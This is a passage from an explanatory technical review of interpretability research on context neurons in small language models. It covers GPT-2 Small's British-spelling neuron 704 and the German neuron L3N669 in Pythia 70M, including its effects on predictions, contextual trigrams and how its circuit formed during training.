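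A first-layer neuron can therefore use these heads to detect a language, topic or style that changes which words occur. It cannot use them to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", except through the small differences in position weight.

### What neuron 704 responds to

Using these constants, Gibson could compute the contribution of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary to every first-layer neuron without running the model on more text. To find neurons that depend strongly on context, Gibson kept those to which at least 20 tokens contributed more than 5.0 in absolute size, so a few odd tokens were not enough for a neuron to qualify. Gibson intended the threshold to select at least 100 neurons, and most of those selected responded to recognisable topics, such as astronomy, religion or computer code.

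The 50 most positive contributions to neuron 704 include "colour", "favour", "centre", "BBC", "Melbourne" and "£". The 50 most negative include "color", "favor", "center", "Texas", "mom" and "baseball". Some entries are word fragments, such as "recogn", which raises the neuron's activation, while "recognize" lowers it. GPT-2 apparently has a single token for "recognize" but splits "recognise" into "recogn" and "ise", so the fragment alone is evidence of British spelling.

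The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so the label cannot have come from that text. This is an advantage over probing, where researchers must think of a context and collect examples of it before they can find a neuron for it, and few people would have thought to test for Commonwealth spelling.

Token contributions can also correct a misleading impression from the strongest activations. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, the web texts that activate neuron 704 most are largely price lists full of "£" signs, so some automated methods label it a finance neuron. The pound sign is strong evidence of British text, and repeating it gives an extreme sum. The American words at the other end of the scale make the finance label implausible.

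The lists have weaknesses too. The top and bottom 50 tokens are only 0.2% of a vocabulary of 50,257, and many small contributions from ordinary words could matter more in a typical text. For example, one neuron's list appears to be about the world wars, but the earlier post suggests that the neuron may combine a signal for war with a negative signal for the twenty-first century. The published labels are also selective. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write them and told it to leave out neurons that looked offensive or responded mainly to meaningless fragments, so the labels can't show what share of the selected neurons have a clear meaning.

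### How well the approximation matches the model

Gibson tested the approximation on 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText. At each position, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model, and calculated what the six heads added to each selected neuron's input. The median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. Predictions with this correlation would leave only about 10% unexplained if their scale and offset were right, so some of the error is systematic. Gibson reports a small bias in some neurons and has no explanation for it.

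Gibson also plotted predictions for pairs of texts, one chosen to activate the neuron and one as a control. The predictions worked well for an astronomy neuron. For a neuron that responds to religious text, the approximation consistently underestimated the six heads' contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words. A calibration text closer to the Bible would probably reduce the error. The British example in these plots is neuron 300, which the appendix lists with neuron 704 under one set of tokens.

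The correlation of 0.95 covers only part of a neuron's input. The current token and the other six heads also contribute, and they can determine whether the neuron is active. Replacing every current token with "the" also makes the test easier, because a different current token has a different query, which may change the contributions. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* estimated a neuron's activation with the other inputs included. The estimates were off by about 0.5 in either direction at individual positions, but they still tended to match the model's activations on whether the neuron was active.

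The signal is also weaker near the start of a text. For the first 50 to 100 tokens, the six heads direct much of their attention to a marker at the beginning of the document. If half of their attention goes to the marker, the words of the text have only half their usual effect. A context neuron may therefore be inactive at this point, even when the words so far are clearly British.

### What the neuron might be used for

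Gibson did not ablate neuron 704 or measure its effect on the logits, so the paper shows what the neuron detects but not how the model uses that information.

The neuron's most obvious possible use is in choosing between British and American spellings. *Positional kernels of attention heads* suggests that the model needs to know the variety of English to make this choice, but does not test this. If the neuron affects spelling directly, its output weights should raise the logit of "colour" relative to "color". Ablating it should then raise the loss on British spellings in British text and have little effect on words with only one spelling. The test words should not appear earlier in the passage, since the model could otherwise copy their spelling. Even without a direct effect, the neuron could still influence spelling through the 11 layers that follow.

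Neuron 300 complicates such a test. It also detects British text, but *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that it writes to the residual stream in the opposite direction. The post suggests that the two neurons partly cancel, which would keep their total output from growing too large. Suppose x is the evidence for British text, and one neuron adds max(0, x) along some direction while the other subtracts max(0, x − 2). The total rises with x until x reaches 2 and then stays at 2. The model would then have something closer to a yes-or-no signal than a count of British words.

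The thresholds here are invented, and nobody has shown that the pair works this way. If it does, ablating neuron 704 alone would leave neuron 300's opposing effect unbalanced. This could hurt the model's performance more than losing information about the variety of English would by itself. Ablating the two neurons separately and then together would help distinguish these effects.

### Why Pythia's first layer cannot do this

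Pythia's first MLP layer receives only the current token because each block runs attention and MLP in parallel. In GPT-2, the MLP layer runs second and takes in the attention layer's output. If r is the residual stream at the start of a block, and normalisation is left out, the blocks compute

GPT-2: r′ = r + Attn(r), then r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

Pythia: r″ = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r)

Pythia's first attention layer can still average over the preceding words, but its result reaches the MLP neurons only in the second block.

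Pythia also encodes position differently. Instead of adding a position vector, it rotates part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the position. A head's preference for one token over another can then change with position, so position and content no longer separate neatly. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia and could not rule this out. A head can still average over a long passage by relying on the components that rotate slowly, or on the three quarters of each query and key that Pythia does not rotate.

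The parallel design rules out only the first MLP layer, so it does not explain why Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mostly in the middle layers, even in a model with 32 layers. Part of the reason may be that many early neurons detect n-grams instead. Gurnee's team took the sizes of the weights and biases as a sign that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Later layers may also separate similar contexts better, because attention heads from the second layer on can average over phrases that earlier layers have detected, not just single words.

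Gibson's threshold may also select different neurons than a one-neuron probe does. It requires only that the context can shift the neuron's input by a large amount. A selected neuron may therefore depend just as strongly on the current token, and this dependence would lower its probe score.

GPT-2 Small also tracks context beyond its first layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found context-tracking features in the outputs of the first four attention layers, though most features in those layers concerned single tokens, word pairs and other syntax. Simple context features also appeared in later layers, and one head in the last layer specialised in tracking long-range context.

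## How the German neuron in Pythia 70M affects predictions

Gibson's analysis of neuron 704 explains what activates a context neuron, but not how the neuron affects the model's output. The most detailed evidence of that effect comes from a German neuron in Pythia 70M, which Gurnee and colleagues found. Quirke and colleagues showed that this neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens and enables later layers to complete certain German phrases.

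The name L3N669 means neuron 669 in layer 3. Numbering starts at 0, so two of the model's six layers come after it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, 8 attention heads per layer, and only 19 million of its 70 million parameters outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons. Any effect L3N669 has through later layers must therefore pass through their 16 attention heads and 4,096 neurons.

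### How much the model relies on the neuron

For each neuron, Quirke's team collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text. They fitted a probe to 16,000 of these activations and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe for L3N669 had an F1 score of about 0.97. If it mistakes German for English as often as English for German, it misclassifies about 3% of activations.

This test compares German only with English, so a neuron that also responded to Dutch would score just as well. Gurnee and colleagues compared each language with eight others, including Dutch, so their search is better evidence that the neuron is specific to German.

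Quirke's team tested whether the model uses the neuron by fixing the neuron's activation at its average for English text while running the model on German text. The loss rose by more than 10%.

Using the English average affects how to interpret this number. Holding the neuron at its German average would probably have raised the loss on German text only slightly, because later layers would still have received a strong German signal. With the English average, those layers receive a value typical of English alongside a residual stream that carries information about German words. Some of the added loss may come from this mismatch, which was rare in training, and the rest from the missing German signal.

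The result also shows that the model has other sources of information about the language besides the neuron. A model with no such information would presumably do much worse than 10%, since it would have to divide its probability between German and English words at every step. The tokens themselves remain in the residual stream, and a word such as "nicht" is strong evidence of German even without L3N669.

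All of the German text came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, as in the work on French. The model was trained on the Pile, which includes these proceedings. Biderman's team describe the Pile as a collection of English-language datasets, so the model may have learned much of its German from parliamentary speeches. Its reliance on the neuron could be larger or smaller in German novels or chat messages, but nobody has reported measuring it.

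### Separating the direct and indirect effects

Let L(a, m) be the loss on a German text when the neuron has activation a and the later layers have outputs m. In a normal run, these are a₁ and m₁. In a run with the neuron held at its English average, they are a₀ and m₀. The three effects are then

total = L(a₀, m₀) − L(a₁, m₁)

direct = L(a₀, m₁) − L(a₁, m₁)

indirect = L(a₁, m₀) − L(a₁, m₁)

The combinations L(a₀, m₁) and L(a₁, m₀) never occur in an ordinary run, so the method needs two passes, one to store the later layers' outputs and one to insert them. Quirke's team took the method from McGrath and colleagues, who had applied it to whole layers and measured the logit of the most likely token instead of the loss.

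L3N669's direct effect reaches only the prediction at its own position. Its indirect effect may pass through a layer 4 neuron that responds to the German signal at the same position, or through an attention head that moves information L3N669 changed at an earlier position.

The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large even on ordinary German text, which Quirke's team had not selected for its dependence on the neuron. The large indirect effect means that the neuron's direct effect on the logits is only part of its contribution.

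Later layers can also counteract a component, as late MLP layers did in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied. If layers 4 and 5 of Pythia 70M only cancelled part of the German neuron's direct effect, inserting m₀ would remove the cancellation and leave the direct effect in place. The loss on German would then probably fall, but it rose. The later layers therefore use the German signal in ways that improve predictions by more than any cancellation worsens them.

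### Raising the logits of common German tokens

Quirke and colleagues used direct logit attribution to see which tokens the neuron directly boosts. They listed the 200 most frequent tokens in the German proceedings and in the English proceedings, leaving out numbers and punctuation. They then removed those that were frequent in both languages, which left 188 tokens for each language, and averaged the neuron's effect over each group.

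The average was strongly positive for common German tokens and close to zero for common English ones. So when the neuron is active, it raises the logits of the German tokens and barely changes those of the English ones.

English tokens still become less likely, even if the neuron doesn't directly lower their logits, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one. If the frequent German tokens have a combined probability of 0.40 and the neuron adds 1 to each of their logits, their combined probability rises to 0.64, and the probability of every other token falls by a factor of 1.69.

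This uses unigram statistics, or how often each token occurs in a kind of text. If " und" made up 2% of German tokens but only 0.02% of all training tokens, a model that started from the overall frequencies would need to add ln 100 (about 4.6) to the token's logit in German text. A neuron that is active only in German can supply part of that increase.

One neuron can directly provide little more than unigram statistics, because it always changes the logits in the same proportions. For example, "bin" (am) is likely after "ich" (I), and "sind" (are) is likely after "wir" (we). If L3N669 is equally active after both pronouns, it raises the logit for "bin" by the same amount in both cases, and the same is true for "sind", so the model needs other components to choose between them.

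The 188 tokens are less than half a percent of a vocabulary of about 50,000, though they make up a much larger share of the text. The averages don't show whether the neuron also raises rarer German tokens or lowers a few of the frequent ones. The list comes from parliamentary proceedings, so some of the tokens may be more typical of parliament than of German in general. Quirke's team did not report how much of the direct effect on the loss comes from these 188 tokens.

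### Contextual n-grams as a gate

Quirke and colleagues studied the German neuron's indirect effect and found what they call contextual n-grams, sequences of tokens that later layers recognise and continue only if the neuron is active.

An invented example shows how this could work. Let n be the evidence that the last few tokens begin a known German phrase, and let g be the signal from the German neuron. A unit in a later layer computes

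ReLU(n + g − 1.3)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit's output weights favour the token that completes the phrase.

| N-gram evidence n | German signal g | n + g − 1.3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When both signals are 1, the output is 0.7. If the German signal g falls to 0, the output does too, even though the phrase is still there. The German signal therefore acts as a gate that determines whether the n-gram evidence has an effect, but it doesn't favour any particular completion through this unit.

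As the last row shows, unusually strong n-gram evidence can activate the unit without any German signal, because the unit adds its two inputs. A unit that multiplied n by g would stay at zero, but an MLP neuron cannot multiply two of its inputs exactly. Pythia's smooth GELU function also makes the gate less sharp than ReLU does. For example, an input of 0.7 gives 0.53, and an input of −0.3 gives −0.11.

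The sum has the same form as the one for a neuron that responds to "return" only in Go code. Such a combination was only a possibility in the Go case, but the German neuron's indirect effect is causal evidence that later layers use the context signal.

To see how the two-pass method separates the gate from the direct push, suppose that the rest of the model gives the completing token log-odds of −1, that the German neuron adds 0.5 directly, and that the later unit adds four times its output. (The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

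| Run | Direct push | From the later unit | Log-odds | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Direct route cut | 0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Indirect route cut | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Neuron ablated | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The direct effect raises the loss by 0.06 and the indirect effect raises it by 0.88, for a total of 0.94, but the ordinary ablation raises it by 1.22. The totals differ because a change in the log-odds has little effect on the loss when the model is already confident. Removing the neuron's direct contribution adds only 0.06 to the loss while the later unit is working, but 0.34 once it is not. Splitting the neuron's importance into direct and indirect percentages would therefore be misleading on tokens like this one.

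### The 189 trigrams

Quirke and colleagues looked for contextual n-grams by searching German text for tokens where ablating L3N669 greatly increased the loss through later layers. They kept a trigram if it met three further conditions:

- The overall increase in loss was high.
- The loss was low when the neuron was intact, so the model normally predicted the phrase well.
- The indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

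A trigram here is three tokens, which need not be three words. Pythia's tokenizer was fitted to the Pile, which contains relatively little German, so it tends to break German words into pieces. As a hypothetical example, it might split "Vorschläge" (proposals) into "Vor", "schl" and "äge". Completing a trigram can then mean finishing a word.

The model might predict the end of a trigram in running text from the rest of the sentence. To rule this out, Quirke's team placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. This filler is recognisably German but has no grammar, topic or meaning. If the model still completes the trigram, and still depends on the neuron to do so, then the start of the trigram and the language are enough for the prediction. The final set contained 189 trigrams.

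In the filler test, ablating L3N669 changes predictions even after a random string of common German tokens, so the neuron must take a different value there than its average in English. Its activation therefore cannot depend entirely on German word order. This is consistent with findings in GPT-2 Small, where attention heads average over the preceding tokens mostly regardless of order, but Quirke's team did not trace how Pythia computes the German signal.

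In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. Doubling the loss squares the probability of the correct token, so a probability of 0.9 would drop to 0.81, and 0.5 would drop to 0.25. Because Quirke's team selected trigrams that already had a low loss, a large percentage increase in loss can correspond to a modest fall in probability.

They confirmed that the increase on these trigrams came from the indirect effect. This result partly follows from how they selected the trigrams, since they had discarded every one whose direct effect was larger. The filler test provides further evidence because it measures the effect again with new surrounding text, where a trigram that had qualified only because of an odd sentence would tend to fail.

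The trigrams show that contextual n-grams exist and that one neuron can control a good number of them. They cannot show how common such phrases are, because Quirke and colleagues say they cherry-picked n-grams for which the neuron matters, and they make no claim about n-grams in general. Other German phrases might not depend on the neuron at all. The model could complete most of these 189 trigrams before they came to depend on the neuron, so it can evidently learn a phrase without that dependence.

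We also cannot tell from these trigrams how much of the indirect effect on ordinary text contextual trigrams explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the indirect effect raises the loss by 0.15 per token on average. If contextual trigrams predict 2% of the tokens, and ablation adds 1.5 to the loss on each of those, they contribute 0.03 to the average, or a fifth of the effect. It would be straightforward to measure the real numbers by drawing German trigrams at random, without regard to the effect of ablation, and recording how many depend on the neuron and by how much.

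English filler would test the gate more directly. With the neuron intact, the model should be worse at completing a contextual trigram after 20 common English tokens than after 20 German ones. Setting L3N669 to its average activation on German text should then restore much of this ability, even though the surrounding tokens are still English. This would show whether the neuron's signal is enough to enable the completion, whereas ablating the neuron on German text shows that the signal is necessary.

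### Many neurons for each phrase

Quirke and colleagues describe the second half of the circuit as late-layer neurons that recognise and continue German n-grams. They also write that the contextual n-grams are "not aligned with the neuron basis". Both descriptions can be true if several neurons together recognise each n-gram and each neuron helps recognise several n-grams.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the evidence for three different phrases, of which at most one is present at a time:

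A = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + g − 1.3)

B = ReLU(n₁ + n₃ + g − 1.3)

In German text (g = 1), the first phrase activates both neurons at 0.7. The second activates only neuron A, and the third activates only neuron B. The output weights can then raise the logits of the three completions by 2A + 2B, 3A − 3B and 3B − 3A.

| Phrase present | A | B | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
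| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Third | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
| Any, with g = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct completion always gets the highest logit, although neither neuron represents only one phrase, which is an example of superposition. The German signal enters both neurons, so it still closes the gate for all three phrases at once.

This arrangement makes the circuit harder for researchers to analyze. Ablating neuron A would damage the first phrase and destroy the second, so the result would not be clean evidence about either. The arrangement also means that the formula with n and g describes a direction in a later layer's activations better than it describes an actual neuron. The two-pass method avoids the difficulty by patching whole layers, but it therefore cannot identify which units are responsible.

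Dedicated n-gram neurons may still exist in other models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) mentions that Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta, that seemed to respond to only a few specific n-grams. Larger OPT models had more of these neurons. Pythia 70M may have too few neurons to dedicate one to a common German phrase.

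### Are unigrams and n-grams enough?

Quirke and colleagues leave open whether the direct push and the contextual n-grams together explain everything L3N669 does. They are confident that contextual n-grams are an important function of the neuron but uncertain whether it contributes to other circuits, and in their workshop abstract they call unlocking these n-grams "one role" of the neuron. They propose settling this by either finding every circuit the neuron takes part in or proving that unigram and n-gram effects are sufficient.

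Sufficiency could be tested without a complete list of circuits. One would hold the neuron at its English average everywhere except along the routes in question, which are its direct path to the logits and its input to the n-gram directions in layers 4 and 5. The fraction of the effect that these routes recover is

(L_ablated − L_kept) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

If the loss is 3.00 with the neuron intact, 3.30 when it is ablated and 3.06 when only these routes are kept, the routes recover 0.24 of the 0.30 increase in loss, or 80%. A fraction close to 1 would suggest that other routes matter little, unless two missing effects happened to cancel. The difficult part is finding the n-gram directions, since no list of single neurons corresponds to them.

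There is some reason to expect a high fraction in such a small model. Michaelov and colleagues tested how well simple statistics predict the probabilities that language models give to words. For more than 1,400 saved versions of models, including Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, they fitted

log p_model(w) ≈ α + β₁ log p₁(w) + β₅ log p₅(w) + γ s(w)

where p₁ is the word's overall frequency, p₅ is its probability given the previous four words, and s measures how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. They counted the n-grams in the training data and used test sentences that were not in it. Early in training, the formula explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then declined, but it never fell below half, even for the largest models. The smaller models also stayed closer to word frequencies, while the larger ones relied more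 on five-word sequences.

The German neuron could still have other functions. Up to half of the variance remains unexplained in some models, and similarity of meaning was still associated with the model's probabilities after Michaelov's team accounted for n-grams. A German neuron could, for example, help later layers prefer German words that fit the topic, which would be neither a unigram nor an n-gram effect. The study also used only English text. Most importantly, it compares a model's outputs with a formula, and a component can do something other than count n-grams even if the final probabilities are close to n-gram frequencies.

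The same reservation applies to a result by Nguyen (2024), which Michaelov and colleagues cite. At best, a rule built from n-grams could match a model's top prediction for 68% to 79% of tokens, depending on the texts and how the rule was selected, but the best rule could differ from one token to the next. The result shows that some n-gram rule usually fits, but not that the model follows it.

German grammar gives a more concrete idea of what else the neuron might support. The word for "the" depends on the gender of the noun and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence. In the singular, the forms are:

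| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

After "mit" (with), which requires the dative, a singular definite article must be "dem" or "der". The choice depends on the gender of the noun, which comes after the article, so a model that reads from left to right has to predict the article without it. At best, the model can divide its probability according to how often each form follows "mit", or infer the likely noun from the topic. Two-word frequencies are enough for the first, simpler strategy.

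Short word sequences are less helpful for predicting a noun that comes several words after its article. In "mit dem von der Kommission vorgeschlagenen Verfahren" (with the procedure proposed by the Commission), four words separate "dem" from its noun, "Verfahren". A five-word sequence ending in "Verfahren" starts at "von", so it omits "dem", which rules out a feminine noun, but includes "der", which belongs to "Kommission". To use the right article, a model has to retain its gender and case over the intervening words.

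In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied whether models represent gender and case in this way, using six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. For sentences with a given gender and case, they computed gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change for it to predict a different article. From many of these gradients, they learned one update that swaps a particular pair of articles in a particular grammatical setting. They also trained the method to produce no update for sentences in any other setting.

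Updating a model's choice of article for one combination of gender and case often affected unrelated combinations that use the same article. If the model chose articles by abstract rules, the update should affect only its own combination, or spread to others in a way that respects gender and case. In GermanBERT, an update from "der" to "die" for feminine genitive nouns raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for those nouns and by 1.40 points for feminine dative nouns. It also raised the probability by 0.66 points for masculine nominative nouns, which take "der" too but share neither the gender nor the case. In text without such articles, the increase was only 0.18 points.

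The weights showed a similar pattern. Among updates for the same pair of articles, the two most similar shared 75% to 90% of their 1,000 most affected weights, averaged over the six models, compared with 39% in a control group whose updates involved different articles. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts, though the largest model showed less of the spread.

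The changes in probability are small because Drechsel's team allowed only updates that left the models' general performance nearly intact. An automatic tool assigned the grammatical labels, and it was right in 82% of the cases the team checked by hand. They did not test any Pythia model or ablate a language neuron, so the study is not evidence about L3N669. The text before a missing article does not determine the article on its own. Four of the six models also read the text after it, and the other two needed an added classifier to do so.

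The findings give mixed evidence on whether the two known effects are sufficient. Correct German requires information that short n-grams do not contain, so a German neuron could help in ways beyond those two effects. But if models handle even a small and regular set of articles partly by memorised association, n-gram-like mechanisms may cover more of German than one would expect from its grammar, especially in a model with 19 million parameters outside its embedding and unembedding matrices.

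Sentences like the one about the Commission could be used to check this. In each pair of test sentences, the four words before a noun would be identical, but an earlier article would differ in gender, so neither the unigram push nor a trigram could distinguish the two. If ablating L3N669 weakened the model's preference for the noun that fits the article, the neuron would have to be supporting something more than unigrams and short n-grams. Pythia 70M may be too small to use the distant article even with the neuron intact, in which case the test would provide no evidence about the neuron.

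## How the German neuron's circuit formed during training

EleutherAI saved each Pythia model 154 times during training, so Quirke and colleagues could repeat their measurements on earlier versions of Pythia 70M. They found the model could complete the German trigrams and tell German from English long before the two abilities became connected. The connection then grew over most of the remaining training, while the loss on the trigrams hardly changed.

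### The timeline in training steps

Quirke's team date events by checkpoint number, but the checkpoints are not evenly spaced. According to Biderman and colleagues, EleutherAI saved the model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens. If checkpoint 0 is the untrained model, checkpoint 10 is step 512, and any later checkpoint c is step 1,000 × (c − 10).

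| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens so far | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | The loss on English, German and the trigrams drops sharply, and many German detectors appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10 billion | Most of the other German detectors have lost their accuracy |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
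| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.97, and the trigrams are only beginning to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 billion | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

The first ten checkpoints after the untrained model cover only 0.4% of training, so a graph drawn by checkpoint number stretches out the start and makes early changes look slower than they were. The model learned the trigrams within a few thousand steps at most, while the neuron's effect on German text took about 80,000 steps to grow from 0.4% to over 10%. The difference is smaller when each period is measured in proportion to the training already completed. Going from step 10,000 to step 90,000 is a ninefold increase, and an early change that lasted from step 256 to step 2,000 would be an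 eightfold one.

The neuron itself also formed over time. Quirke and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract of the same study that it formed gradually, but in the full paper they wrote that it formed mostly during the early drop in loss. Its F1 scores fit both descriptions, reaching 0.9 by step 3,000 and 0.97 by step 20,000.

The team's choice of trigrams may exaggerate the growth. They searched for trigrams that depend strongly on the neuron. If they used the fully trained model for this search, they would have missed any trigram that depended on the neuron at step 20,000 but no longer did at the end of training. However, the neuron's effect on ordinary German text, which they did not select this way, also grew.

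### Second-order circuits

By checkpoint 20 the model could complete the trigrams, and L3N669 could distinguish German from English, but ablating the neuron had almost no effect on how well the model completed the trigrams. These two parts then joined into what Quirke and colleagues call a second-order circuit, one that forms when two existing circuits become connected.

They say both parts had their own functions before this happened. The n-gram circuit raised the logits of the correct completions, and the German detector helped model German word frequencies. But the detector's contribution must have been small at this stage, since ablating L3N669 at step 10,000 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%.

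The gate example shows how two circuits could become connected without changing the model's predictions for German phrases. Suppose that a later unit starts out as ReLU(n − 0.3), where n is the evidence for a phrase, and takes no account of the German signal g. During training, its weight w on the German signal and its threshold rise together:

ReLU(n + w·g − 0.3 − w)

For a true German phrase, n and g are both 1, so the two terms in w cancel and the output is always 0.7. Once w reaches 1, the formula becomes that of the gated unit, ReLU(n + g − 1.3).

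| Weight w | German phrase (n = 1, g = 1) | Same phrase, neuron ablated (g = 0) | False signal in English (n = 0.6, g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of outputs reproduce the pattern in Pythia. The model's performance on the phrases stays the same while ablation does more and more damage. This does not explain why training would increase w, since every value of w works equally well for these phrases.

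### Does the gate reduce interference?

Quirke and colleagues conjecture that the gate reduces interference. If German phrases share neurons with many other n-grams, unrelated text may partly activate the detectors for those phrases. In the last column of the table, where English text produces a false signal of 0.6, the ungated unit outputs 0.3 and the fully gated unit outputs 0.

The gate would not help with false signals in German text, where the fully gated unit computes 0.6 + 1 − 1.3 and also outputs 0.3. If the conjecture is right, gating should therefore improve predictions on non-German text and change little on German phrases. The flat trigram loss is consistent with this but is not evidence of a gain on non-German text, which Quirke's team did not measure.

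The gain could be very small. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the unit adds four times its output to a German token's logit. A false output of 0.3 then adds 1.2, which multiplies the token's odds by 3.3. If the token had a probability of 0.001 at that point in an English text, the loss on the correct English token rises by only

ln(1 + 0.001 × 2.32) ≈ 0.002

If the German token had a probability of 0.05, perhaps because it is a fragment that also occurs in English words, the loss would rise by 0.11. Even small gains on English text could shape the weights, because the Pile is mostly English. If one token in 1,000 were German, lowering the loss by 0.0001 on every other token would reduce the average loss about as much as lowering it by 0.1 on the German tokens.

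A gain this small would not be visible in the average loss on English, which also reflects everything else that changes in the model. A better test would use the two-pass method on English text, giving later layers the neuron's average activation for German while keeping the neuron's direct path to the logits at its usual English value. In the example, this turns the gated unit back into ReLU(n − 0.3). If the conjecture is right, the loss would rise, mostly at positions where the text partly resembles a German phrase, and German completions would become more probable there.

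Sending a German signal into English text might also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to interference. Comparing checkpoints would avoid this problem because it requires no intervention. At step 10,000, before the gate had formed, the model should assign too much probability to German completions at these English positions, and the excess should shrink as the trigrams come to depend on the neuron.

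The team also mention "internal memory management" as a possible purpose of the gate. It might let the model use the same units for a German phrase in German text and an English phrase elsewhere. This could improve predictions for other phrases, so researchers would have to look for a benefit there as well as in the false German completions.

### Other explanations for the growing dependence

The trigrams could have come to depend on the neuron even if the gate had no benefit. Suppose that the later unit computes

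ReLU(a·n + b·g − 0.3)

and that the phrase occurs only in German, so that n and g are both 1 whenever it appears. Any pair of weights with a + b = 1 then gives 0.7. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction d at each step, would favour some of these pairs over others. The loss on the phrase pushes a and b back up by equal amounts because their inputs are equal. If it exactly restores their sum, one step changes them to

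a − d·a + d/2 and b − d·b + d/2

so the difference between them shrinks by the fraction d. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the weight slowly spreads from the phrase signal to the German signal. Once b passes 0.3, the unit would respond to every German token, so the spread would stop there unless the threshold also rose. At that point a is 0.7, and ablating the German neuron lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4.

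This process would be gradual and would leave predictions for German phrases unchanged, as in Pythia. It would also reduce interference as a side effect, since the false English signal would now give 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12 instead of 0.3. An improvement on English text would therefore not show that interference drove the change. Comparing phrases would be more informative. If reducing interference is the cause, phrases that often have partial matches in English should come to depend on the neuron more than phrases that rarely do, whereas the number of partial matches should matter little if the cause is weight decay. Retraining the model without weight decay would be a more direct test but would take more compute.

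The gate may also have existed earlier but relied on other neurons. Around checkpoint 10, Pythia 70M had many German detectors. If the others still supplied the signal, ablating L3N669 alone would have done little damage, and the dependence on L3N669 would have grown as they disappeared. Most had lost their accuracy by checkpoint 15, yet the model still hardly depended on L3N669 to complete the trigrams at checkpoint 20, so a direct shift from the other detectors to L3N669 does not fit the dates well. But detectors with lower F1 scores could together have carried the signal for longer. Testing the trigrams after English filler at checkpoint 20 would help to settle this. If the model completed them less well than after German filler, it already had some kind of gate.

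Later work on a code model also found that performance stayed stable while dependence on particular neurons grew. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B through 2 trillion tokens of training. It examined 16 elements of Python for which the grammar largely determines some of the tokens that follow, such as the colon at the end of "for x in y". The loss on these tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training. At three points in training, Wilam removed the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most to each element and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.

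| Tokens so far | Median extra loss from removing the responsive neurons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Its cause is also unclear, and could be reduced interference, weight decay or something else. Still, the increase suggests that growing dependence without better performance is not limited to German or to very small models.

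Unlike L3N669, which kept its role, the neurons responsible for a Python element kept changing during training. Only 14% of the set at 84 billion tokens remained in the set at the end. Removing the earlier set from the final model did little more damage than removing random neurons (interval −0.01 to 0.42). A function can therefore move to different neurons while the loss stays flat, so the early ablations of L3N669 cannot by themselves rule out a gate.

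*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) similarly reports that, even after accuracy had stopped rising, some features in Pythia 1B developed from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs.

### The short-lived German neurons

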